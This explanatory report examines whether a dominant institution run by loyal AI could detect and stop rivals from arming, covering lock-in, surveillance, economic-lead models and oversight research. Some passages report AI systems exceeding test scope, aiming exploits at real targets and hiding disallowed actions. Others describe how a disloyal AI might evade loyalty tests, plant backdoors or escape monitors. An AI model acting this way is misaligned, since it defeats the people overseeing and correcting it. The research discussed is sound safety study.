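# Could a dominant institution with stably aligned AI keep its rivals from arming, and how would it detect them?

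## The question and its assumptions

In writing on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence, a dominant institution is a state, coalition or world government that has uncontested military and economic superiority and aims to keep it. None exists today, but several writers argue that advanced AI could make one feasible. They also argue that AI could let such an institution hold its position for a very long time, because it would no longer have to rely on people, who age, change their minds and sometimes switch sides.

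Suppose an institution holds nearly all the world's military power, and its soldiers, inspectors and administrators are AI systems loyal to it. A group wants to end its rule, perhaps the officers of a former national army or a few hundred well-funded engineers. Could the group arm itself without the institution noticing? If the institution did notice, would that be early enough to stop them?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue at length that a dominant institution could last. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, though roughly human-level ability is enough for their argument. The institution they describe has uncontested military and economic dominance and tries to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible. It can also produce as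 many stably aligned AI systems as it wants, meaning systems that keep pursuing the goals their makers gave them.

The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives a more concrete picture, in which a global hegemon wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. It then builds military and police AIs that obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal machines, and defer to the original AGI in doubtful cases. The hegemon stores copies of that AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in several locations. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check them, as if American judges could question Madison and Hamilton.

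### What a challenge would involve

A rival could break this arrangement through a defensive challenge, by becoming too strong to coerce. For instance, a breakaway region might acquire forces that the institution cannot overcome, so that the institution survives but no longer dominates. In a destructive challenge, the rival gains the means to destroy the institution or what it depends on, such as the computing centres that run its AI and the power stations that supply them. The two challenges differ in what the rival achieves, and the same weapon can serve for both. A group with a nuclear arsenal may prefer to threaten an attack rather than carry it out, and a credible threat could be enough to protect it from coercion.

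The institution's main protection against destruction is redundancy, which means keeping copies of everything essential in many places so that losing some does not matter. Software makes this unusually easy, because the institution can copy its AI staff as well as its records. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that once information, AI systems and the resources for recovery are spread across the Earth, only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy the institution. Intelligent action remains a serious threat because an enemy, unlike an earthquake, can plan to hit many places at once or look for a weakness that all the copies share.

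A group that wants either kind of capability has good reason to hide. A covert programme is an organised effort to gain a forbidden capability while hiding it. The institution's inspectors would look for its signatures, meaning observable traces such as heat, power use, purchases or unusual staff. They would also have to find it early enough for the institution to act. If inspectors need four years to find a programme, the institution has a year to act against one that takes five years, but is too late to stop one that takes eighteen months. Some means of destruction may also leave so few traces that only a close watch on individuals would reveal them. This concern underlies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that civilisation might need extensive surveillance to survive.

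### Why military dominance matters for lock-in

The question is of interest because of lock-in, a point after which some important feature of the long-term future, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely to change. Finnveden and colleagues say a feature becomes locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterward. Human extinction would be a lock-in under this definition.

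The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires specifying who would make the change and what options they have. It is unclear, for example, whether a change is "possible" if only AIs could make it and they were built to reject it. MacAskill has a similar worry about rulers who could change their minds but won't. He considers the uncertainty-based definition the best he knows, but notes that it doesn't sharply separate lock-in from weaker forms of lasting influence. Finnveden and colleagues concede that it also treats a rash decision to fix today's values in the same way as the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to argument.

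On this definition, military dominance alone does not produce lock-in, because a ruler whom nobody can remove might still abdicate or adopt a new creed. Dominance does stop other people from forcing a change, which has mattered a great deal in the past. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and ended with Germany's defeat in the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation, and its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. If one institution governed the whole world, or dominated it completely, no outsiders could force such changes.

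Rebellion is the other familiar danger, and Finnveden and colleagues treat two forms of it separately. In the first, which includes many coups, the army or the security forces either lead the attempt or stand aside when they could have stopped it. A regime with AI soldiers and police, aligned with its goals, would not face that risk, because it would have no essential supporters who might defect. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind, or train an AI that closely imitated it, and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Strikes and boycotts would also stop working, since the institution would not need anyone's labour, and opponents could harm it only by doing something actively destructive. In the second form, a rebellion succeeds even though the regime's supporters fight it throughout, and here the institution would rely on its superiority in force. The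 question of arms matters so much because an armed challenge is most of the danger that remains once loyal machines do all the essential work.

One might object that succession after a ruler's death is the main thing that undoes regimes, but the evidence is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing disappeared. If Sandberg is roughly right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and immortality without military security would do little to prolong their rule. The historical cases answer the objection that every future regime must be unstable because every past one was, since they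 show that the causes of instability might not recur. They do not show that a future regime would last.

If the chance of overthrow stays at one per cent a year, a regime has even odds of lasting about 69 years. For even odds of lasting a million years, the yearly chance has to average less than about one in 1.4 million. No institution could plausibly start out that secure, but it may not have to. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use them to become secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to gain forty more. MacAskill's term for this, published by Forethought, is "lock-in escape velocity". The early decades would then be the rivals' best opportunity, and they are also the period for which evidence from existing technology is most informative.

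### Winning dominance, keeping it, and whether it would be good

This report asks whether an institution that already dominates could keep its dominance. How it came to dominate is a separate question. MacAskill thinks that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates the development of better AI, could turn even a small lead by one country or alliance into a decisive advantage. The main claim of Finnveden and colleagues instead assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the power to defend itself. They argue about what is feasible and say little about how likely it is. The route to dominance would affect the starting position, because countries that had lost a race might still have hidden stockpiles and experienced weapons scientists, while countries that had joined by treaty might have given up their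 stockpiles under inspection.

The other question is whether anyone should want the institution to succeed. MacAskill is pessimistic about dictatorship in particular, because he thinks a global dictator is more likely than the average person to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and need never hear an opposing view. However, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to make some basic human rights permanent, or to design an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An institution able to prevent revolution could still let its population change it by voting. A system for finding secret weapons programmes would be much the same under a tyranny as under a democracy, so evidence that it works is not a reason to build it.

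Armed rivals would hardly be a problem in a future where nobody wanted to rebel. MacAskill expects that most new beings after AGI will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that it may become possible to choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator who was certain that nobody would ever want to rebel would not need to watch anyone. A contest between inspectors and covert programmes therefore assumes that at least part of the population still has wishes of its own.

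### Loyal AI is an assumption

Everything so far assumes stable alignment, which nobody has achieved. Finnveden and colleagues require an aligned system to be at least as good at pursuing the institution's goal as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated human. It may make accidental mistakes, but it never chooses an action because that action would undermine the institution. The system must also stay aligned, and learning about the world may change its goals. Their remedies include often resetting systems to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested, having copies with less experience supervise those with more, and taking a majority vote among systems with slightly different histories. They think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate unwanted changes in a system's goals, though they are less sure of this than of their argument about fending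 off rivals.

They also argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem than today's AI companies do. It could make do with human-level systems and use slow, expensive methods, because it could forbid others to run faster, less careful AI. This argument is somewhat circular, since dominance makes alignment easier, but the institution is supposed to owe its lasting dominance to aligned AI. It would need systems loyal enough to get it through the early period, before it could suppress the competition and take its time.

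Current systems do not meet the standard. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the team at the AI company Anthropic that studies the inner workings of its models, reports that AI systems, including Anthropic's own Claude, have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. He is concerned that overseers will catch less of this as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's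 general-release models were off, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use, but the concern with an army of AI soldiers is how they would behave without external safeguards.

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without the company having noticed, partly because they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A dominant institution could not rely much on such limits, because it would need AI capable enough to run its armed forces. Anthropic also acknowledges reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken any loyalty checks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their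 work relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. This outside check therefore depended heavily on what the developer chose to share, though the reviewers expect later reviews to run on different terms.

The question is worth asking only if somebody solves alignment. If alignment never improves, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would end up in control, not that rebels would have better odds. The contest between an institution and its human rivals would then matter much less.

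### The available evidence

No institution has ever combined this degree of superiority with a staff of loyal AI, so there is no direct test. The theoretical work consists of arguments from stated premises and formal models of how an economic lead grows and how well redundancy protects. Case histories describe states that built nuclear, biological or chemical weapons while other states tried to detect or stop them, but those other states used human inspectors and did not govern the territory they were inspecting. Technical assessments and detection studies cover what weapons can do and what sensors or records can pick up. Past computer attacks give some idea of how far a shared flaw can spread, and there are cost estimates for watching whole populations. Each of these sources was produced for another purpose, so applying it to a dominant institution requires judging what loyal AI would change.

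## The argument that rivals could be stopped

The eighth section of *AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest argument that a dominant institution with loyal AI would be almost impossible to overthrow. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the institution could stop every human or AI that does not share its goals if it were prepared to watch everybody all the time. They also argue, with less confidence, that far less surveillance would be enough.

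### The argument in steps

The claim about total surveillance depends on the premises below. Finnveden and colleagues do not state the last one, but their conclusion requires it.

1. The institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, and it tries to survive and keep its power to coerce.
2. It can produce any number of stably aligned AI systems, each at least as good as a human at any task.
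3. These systems can therefore do everything its survival depends on, including commanding the armed forces, gathering intelligence, producing energy and goods, and running the administration.
4. Opponents therefore cannot bring the institution down by refusing to work. They have to do something actively harmful.
5. Loyal AI systems can far outnumber both humans and disloyal AI systems, so the institution can watch all of them as closely as it needs to.
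6. A serious attempt to overthrow the institution would take many actions that a loyal watcher could recognise as dangerous, so the watchers would very probably catch it.
7. Once the watchers catch an attempt, the institution can stop it in time, and does.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that no opponent on Earth would overthrow the institution. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be just as powerful, but according to the models they cite, any contact is probably billions of years away.

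Most of the early steps follow from the definition of AGI. Humans already supply armies and governments on an enormous scale, so AI systems that match humans at every task could do so too. If only markets could coordinate so much production, loyal AIs could trade with one another. Administration looks manageable because China already governs close to a fifth of the world's population, and an institution that can copy its managers could put the same trusted official in every office. But an institution that could do without human workers might still rely on them. If it left its power stations to human crews, perhaps to keep people in work, it would still be vulnerable to a strike.

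Replacing people with AI also changes who could betray the institution. A traditional coup needs officers, any of whom might refuse or talk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent AI could subvert any political or military authority. For example, an engineer might have inserted a backdoor, a hidden way of taking control. Finnveden and colleagues exclude this by assumption, since an AI with such a backdoor would not be stably aligned. In practice the institution would have to make sure its AI had no backdoor, and one failure could do more damage than any one disloyal general.

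*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents can hack, break laws and work against a regime from a distance, and they lack the loyalty and readiness for sacrifice on which strong states have relied. Automation will also leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. The points about AI concern unaligned systems, so they challenge only the argument's assumption that the AI is loyal. The point about citizens is compatible with the argument, because people whom the economy no longer needs have more reason to rebel but have lost the power to strike.

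Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution with no use for humans could in principle replace the entire population with loyal AIs, an "omnicidal" step that they think goes far beyond what stability requires. In their milder example, which they also consider excessive, a separate aligned AGI constantly watches each person. By assumption, this would work at least as well as having a loyal human follow each person around, and they estimate that it would use only a small fraction of the economy's capacity. The watchers would make mistakes, but a plot against the whole institution would probably need a long series of risky actions, and the institution could adapt after each mistake it noticed.

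A plot that needs many risky actions can be hard to hide even if each action is unlikely to be noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 30 such actions and the watchers have a one-in-ten chance of noticing each. If those chances are independent, the plot has about a 4% chance of staying hidden throughout. But they may not be independent, because a single disguise, such as a company that really does make vaccines, could hide all 30 actions.

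### How much control would be enough

Finnveden and colleagues use total surveillance only to show that control is possible. The minimum control needed is harder to estimate, and they call this part of their argument more speculative. They suggest that some essential work could go to imperfectly aligned AIs under limited supervision, or to several suppliers who are unlikely to fail at the same time. The institution would still have to control access to military capabilities and stop anyone from leaving for parts of space it did not yet govern, where they could build their own civilisation. It probably would not have to suppress ideas, since the population could believe whatever it liked without threatening loyal AIs. The exceptions would be arguments that could corrupt the AIs and knowledge of technologies too dangerous to let spread.

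Finnveden and colleagues consider two kinds of military challenge from a rival. In a defensive challenge, the rival has to catch up with an institution that can make itself superior by a very large margin. They think this would be very difficult, and that any attempt would be easy to spot even without much surveillance. In a destructive challenge, the rival doesn't need a comparable army or economy, but it has to destroy every copy of everything important, anywhere in the world. Preventing that might take extensive surveillance, as Bostrom has argued. They reply that every civilisation hoping to avoid imminent destruction would have to deal with such threats, so the burden would not be unique to lock-in. Their main remaining doubt is about cyberattacks.

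If this argument is right, the institution could leave most people almost unwatched and monitor only heavy industry, dangerous materials and launch sites. This would be far less oppressive than having a machine watch each person, but whether it worked would depend more on what rivals could build and how small they could make it.

### Would a large build-up stay visible?

Armies used to need shipyards, barracks and steelworks, which are hard to hide. A build-up becomes easier to hide if technology lets a small site do the work of a large one. If a rival needs the output of 10,000 ordinary factories to defend a region, and a new automated workshop produces as much as 100 such factories, the rival needs only 100 workshops, which might pass for warehouses. If the institution adopts the same workshops, its forces can grow a hundredfold, and the rival again needs 10,000 sites. A wide margin therefore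 keeps a build-up visible only while the institution keeps improving its technology or stops others from improving theirs.

This is in some tension with another claim in *AGI and Lock-in*, that stability for millions of years on Earth is especially feasible because it is compatible with complete stagnation. Stagnation would help keep the AIs loyal, since they would have little new to learn. But an institution that stopped developing would have to make everyone else stop too, which would mean looking for small laboratories as well as large arsenals.

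Some weapons might never need a large build-up. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) argues that smaller states could use autonomous cyber systems to disrupt or deter larger powers without fighting a conventional war, and that these systems are developed in secret. The argument rests on analogies with earlier strategic technologies, and disruption falls well short of lasting resistance. A group that can black out a city for a week could still be arrested. But if the threat of a blackout deterred the institution from acting, its superiority in ships and aircraft would be of little use.

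A small project could also grow large out of sight in space. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes small spacecraft carrying an AGI and general-purpose nanoscale robots, which build an industrial base when they arrive. If a rival had that technology, the institution would need to catch the launch, because the build-up might be light years away by the time it was large enough to see.

### From detection to response

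Finnveden and colleagues discuss how the institution would notice threats but largely assume that it would then stop them. Overwhelming force makes this plausible, but the institution must also be sure enough of what it has seen, decide to act, and reach the site before the rival finishes arming.

Certainty may be hard to get even with good sensors. Suppose inspectors monitor 100,000 laboratories and workshops, one of which hides a weapons programme. Their system always flags that site, but it also flags 1% of the others. The inspectors would have about 1,000 suspect sites, and a raid on one picked at random would almost certainly be a mistake. Loyal AIs could follow up every lead and shorten the list, but that would take time, and a rival could plant false leads to slow them down.

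Aligned AI would not guarantee that the institution acts, because it would carry out its makers' wishes, including a wish not to intervene. A constitution might forbid raids without proof, or a governing coalition might disagree about whether a breakaway region was worth a war. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, which would address the problem that they cannot trust each other's promises. An institution could similarly commit itself to act by having AI respond automatically to any forbidden build-up. It would then have no chance to reconsider if the evidence was wrong, or if the rival already had a weapon that an attack might set off.

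Rivals also have reason to act before any of this machinery exists. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries may be tempted to start a preventive conflict to stop the United States from acquiring AI that outperforms humans across most or all cognitive tasks. They might risk nuclear war to avoid what they saw as an existential threat to their sovereignty. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, list stealing an AI's weights, cutting corners on safety and launching military strikes among the drastic steps that excluded countries might take. They recommend giving those countries major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. *AGI and Lock-in* starts from uncontested dominance, so its argument does not cover this earlier period, which may be the most dangerous one.

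### Watching an AI more capable than the watcher

Part of the population might be AI systems that are not robustly aligned, and these would be harder to guard against than human opponents. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a loyal AI might not understand what a much more capable one intended or what its actions would lead to. For example, a monitor might read every order the more capable AI placed with a chemical supplier and still not recognize what the ingredients would make.

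The same difficulty arises in their account of loyalty tests. Testers at least as capable as the system can recognise any harmful action that it could recognise, and can notice flaws that would reveal the test. Less capable testers have neither advantage. The institution could make each new system only slightly more capable than its individual testers, and have several of them, with more processing power, check each of its decisions. Even then, a disloyal system could wait to misbehave until it saw a signal that no tester can produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to factor. The institution could supervise the system whenever such a signal appeared, or try to read its intentions from its internal workings.

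Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight deteriorates as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from escaping or deceiving it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the probability that an overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* is

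1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent at a game wins about one time in eleven. The same gain in general ability can improve each side's skill at a particular game by a different amount, so Engels and colleagues measured the two sides separately.

They used four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion and voting.
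- In Debate, a judge decides which of two opposing debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malfunction in a program and another inspects it.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company over five simulated months, while another plays its monitor.

More capable judges did better in Debate, but more capable debaters did hardly any better. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no better at deceiving the inspectors than those of weaker models.

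Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of success if a trusted model vetted a somewhat stronger one, which vetted the next, until the chain covered a gap of 400 points in general ability. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. They estimated it at 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and lower for larger gaps.

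A chain of guards that fails nine times in ten would be useless to a dominant institution, but the games differ from the institution's situation in important ways. The models were pretending to escape, the backdoors were simpler than real ones, and the systems were well behind those of late 2026. An institution could also assign thousands of monitors to one suspect, cut off its access to the outside world and check it again the following week. However, the Debate game assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, and advanced AIs might instead collude to deceive the judge.

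A simpler experiment by the same team is more encouraging for the monitor. In a counting game with a known perfect strategy, models stopped improving once they had found it, and greater general ability gave them no further advantage. Hiding a reactor may be similar, because there are only so many ways to disguise its heat. If so, a human-level monitor could keep up with a superhuman opponent. But if there is no such limit on how well an AI can hide a harmful purpose in software or scientific work, the monitor will fall behind.

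Oversight of real systems also depends on conditions that may not last. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. For example, today's models often reason in readable text, which lets a monitor follow complicated plans. Monitoring actions alone provides a baseline where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but it is not sufficient. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI easy to monitor are already weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers can inspect their own models, but an institution that came across a rival's AI might be able to observe only its actions.

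Finnveden and colleagues answer that the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by banning any AI better than its own. If it stayed ahead through research, it would keep building successors more capable than the AIs checking their alignment, and would risk a mistake with each generation. A ban would avoid this risk, but the institution would have to monitor AI research everywhere for as long as the ban lasted. Everyone would also forgo any medicines, cheap energy or other benefits that better AI might have brought.

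Wei Dai raised a related difficulty in the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. If an institution halted philosophy to protect its values but kept developing technology, the new technology would often raise philosophical questions, including how to use it safely. Dai also doubted that anyone could design a filter to block every argument that exploits a flaw in an AI's reasoning. Finnveden replied that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative", confining most AIs to narrow jobs and having only a few work on engineering, though he thought this seemed like a bad idea. Such an institution would probably fall behind a less cautious rival, so it would depend even more on the ban.

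### Would every civilisation need the same surveillance?

The reply that the costs are not unique to lock-in is convincing for threats to civilisation as a whole. If a few people could engineer a pathogen that killed most of humanity, a democracy would want to find them as much as a dictatorship would. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse count surveillance and lie detection among the tools that could help the powerful lock in their views, but note that better surveillance could also help stop bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup.

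Some of the surveillance would nevertheless serve only the institution. If a breakaway region built air defences and stockpiled food, it would endanger nobody's survival, and a world without a hegemon might have little reason to look for these preparations. A dominant institution would look for them because they might make the region impossible to coerce. The same is true of a weapon that could wreck the institution's computing centres without harming the population. A divided world might also want a ban on superior AI for safety, but the institution would have the further motive of protecting its lead.

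The two purposes also call for different information. Inspectors trying to prevent engineered pandemics would track DNA orders and laboratory equipment and could discard nearly everything else, while those looking for future rebels would want to know about friendships, money and political opinions. In practice, rulers may not keep the two purposes separate. MacAskill mentions widely accessible bioweapons and highly persuasive new ideologies in the same passage on upheavals that could follow an intelligence explosion, and says widespread surveillance could help those in power reduce some of these risks.

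A civilisation with many centres of power might also prefer other protections, such as faster vaccine production, to catching every offender. The reply therefore shows that not all the harm from surveillance should be counted against lock-in, because some of that surveillance would be worth having anyway. It does not establish how much surveillance the institution would add.

### AI enforcement without a hegemon

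MacAskill's account of AI-enforced institutions does not depend entirely on global dominance. The AGI enforcing a constitution could serve a single country, and its influence could last indefinitely if that country later became the dominant world power or kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves by treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs would obey the treaty. Verification would require advances in interpretability, the study of an AI's internal workings to find out what it has learned. MacAskill thinks both sides would find some such treaties desirable because they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

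MacAskill also describes how the world could become stable without any one power dominating. Under defence-dominance, holding territory or resources is much easier and cheaper than conquering them, so several powers could keep what they have. In the past this advantage was temporary, because new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. He suggests that advanced technology could make it permanent, especially in space, where the first to settle a star system might be able to hold it indefinitely.

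This possibility weakens the claim that a defensive challenge would be easy to see. If taking a mountain region requires a hundred times the military resources needed to hold it, a rival with 2% of the institution's resources could hold out even if the institution used everything it had. The institution's lead therefore has to be large compared with the defender's advantage, and the greater that advantage, the smaller the build-up its inspectors have to catch. Technology that would help a divided world stay divided would also make it harder for one institution to rule, unless it had already disarmed everyone else.

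In lock-in escape velocity, rulers use each secure period to prepare a longer one. MacAskill thinks they can also entrench more over time. A group might at first ensure only that it stays in power, and fix particular laws later. The point of no return could then come well before the technology for permanent control exists, and he thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible. His example is the American founders, whose liberal values have lasted for 250 years in modified form. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future.

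Finnveden and colleagues add that an institution building stability this way would not need all the necessary resources or technology at the start. Gradual progress makes the project easier to begin but does not guarantee success. If each period carried the same one-in-ten risk of losing power, the institution would have about a 35% chance of keeping power through ten of them, so the periods have to become safer as well as longer.

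The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. Reviewing an earlier book by MacAskill in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change, and that software decays even though it does not age. Resetting AI systems to a tested state, as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes, at least partly answers this objection. Hanson also doubts that any power will take over the world, because he thinks a sudden leap by one AI is unlikely. This doubt is about how an institution would become dominant, so it does not weaken the argument about what a dominant institution could do. More persuasively, he warns that a central authority strong enough to restrain competition, even to give humanity time to reflect on its values, might become the permanent ruler that people wanted to avoid.

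### What the argument can establish

Finnveden and colleagues describe their case about outside threats as solid. That seems reasonable for the version with total surveillance, since it is hard to see how human rebels would defeat an institution with unlimited loyal AI, a monopoly of force and a ban on anything smarter. It seems too strong for the version with light surveillance, which relies on empirical guesses about how large a dangerous programme has to be and how easy it is to detect.

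Even the stronger version only claims that lock-in is feasible, and Dai questioned how useful such a claim is without an estimate of what lock-in would sacrifice. If the only workable method sacrificed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than the method's technical feasibility. Another commenter, Trammell, asked whether a world government might accept some risk that its values would drift in exchange for, say, ten times as much usable data storage. Finnveden expected the institution to have enough resources to protect its most important files, but agreed that some value systems might not consider that protection worthwhile.

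A third exchange shows that the feasibility of alignment is weak evidence that it will happen. The philosopher Michael Plant asked how the work's optimism about alignment fitted with predictions that AI will destroy humanity. Finnveden replied that people who make those predictions tend to agree that alignment is possible with enough time, and quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of them. Yudkowsky thinks a textbook from a century in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but he expects disaster because nobody has that textbook.

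Estimating how likely lasting dominance is requires other evidence, and writers who have tried differ in emphasis. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls it "a tall order" that no totalitarian state has come close to achieving, but sees some chance that new technology will change this. MacAskill thinks that lasting control of some kind is fairly likely to become possible this century, and that some people will then try to use it. He cites the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which killed about 200,000 Cathars in southern France, and the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. These cases are good evidence that rulers want to eliminate rivals and rival beliefs. They are much weaker evidence about whether a ruler with loyal AI could find a hidden laboratory in time, which depends on what the laboratory needs, what traces it leaves and how quickly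 it can finish its work.

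## Models of economic lead and of redundancy

A hidden laboratory's needs depend on whether its owners want to resist the institution or destroy it. Simple mathematical models of both tasks support part of Finnveden and colleagues' case, but each model leaves out something that a determined rival would try to exploit.

### How a lead can widen without a fight

In recent history, economic growth has been roughly exponential, with output rising by about the same percentage every year. If two economies grow at the same rate, the larger one keeps its proportional lead but does not extend it. For example, if one produces 60 units, the other produces 40, and both grow at 3% a year, the first will still be one and a half times as large in a century.

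Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers a different pattern in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under superexponential growth, the growth rate itself rises over time. A rich country today can buy more machines but cannot quickly buy more workers. If AI and robots could do every kind of work, it could turn output directly into labour, use the labour to produce more output, and repeat the process. Davidson illustrates the result with a hyperbolic equation:

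*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *Y*(*t*) is its output after *t* years. Its growth rate at any moment is a constant *k* times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

With the same starting outputs of 60 and 40 and *k* = 0.0005, the larger economy initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
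|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | about 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

For two decades little seems to change. By year 30 the larger economy is growing at 30% a year and the smaller at 5%, and the contest is decided by year 33.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, a little under 17 years behind. That delay never gets longer, but it matters more as growth accelerates. If both economies eventually settled into doubling every two years, a 17-year delay would amount to more than eight doublings, and the leader would be over 300 times as large. Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. He finds it plausible that technology could eventually allow output to double in weeks.

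The equation cannot hold for long, because it gives the larger economy infinite output after 33 years and four months. It can describe a period of acceleration, but some physical limit must end that period. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. If they are right, the lead stays roughly the same as it was at the start.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

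Davidson then tests the argument against several objections, beginning with trade. Countries that trade with one another grow together, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the others would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading without being outgrown.

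One country might meet this condition. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. The analogy is loose, since Britain started from a much smaller share and so had more room to rise. But the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output, so a coalition could meet the condition without such a gain. A dominant institution, which by definition has uncontested economic superiority, would presumably meet it from the start.

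However, no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of total output and would still be on course to outgrow the rest. Alternatively, it could threaten to end trade to negotiate better terms, or withdraw gradually.

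In his equation, the time left before output shoots upward is 1/(*kY*), so cutting output to a third triples the wait. The later a break in trade comes, the less delay it adds. If the larger economy in the example stopped trading at the start, it would wait 100 years instead of 33. If it stopped in year 33, it would wait one year instead of four months. A leader therefore has good reason to keep trading until it is growing very fast, and by then its rivals may have little left to bargain with.

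Precedent is also a worry, especially for a coalition. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reply works only if the government already controls its own territory, so applying it to a world government assumes that such a government can put down rebels.

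### How fast can a rival copy?

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can buy a sample, take it apart and learn from it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century, partly by adopting technologies already developed elsewhere. Davidson points out that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing that performance rose with computing time, made similar systems much easier to build.

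Davidson also expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology, because abundant AI labour would be best used in combination with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI systems might instruct workers in German factories on how to build robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power or by an alliance extending today's export controls on chips. He is less certain of this than of anything else in the argument.

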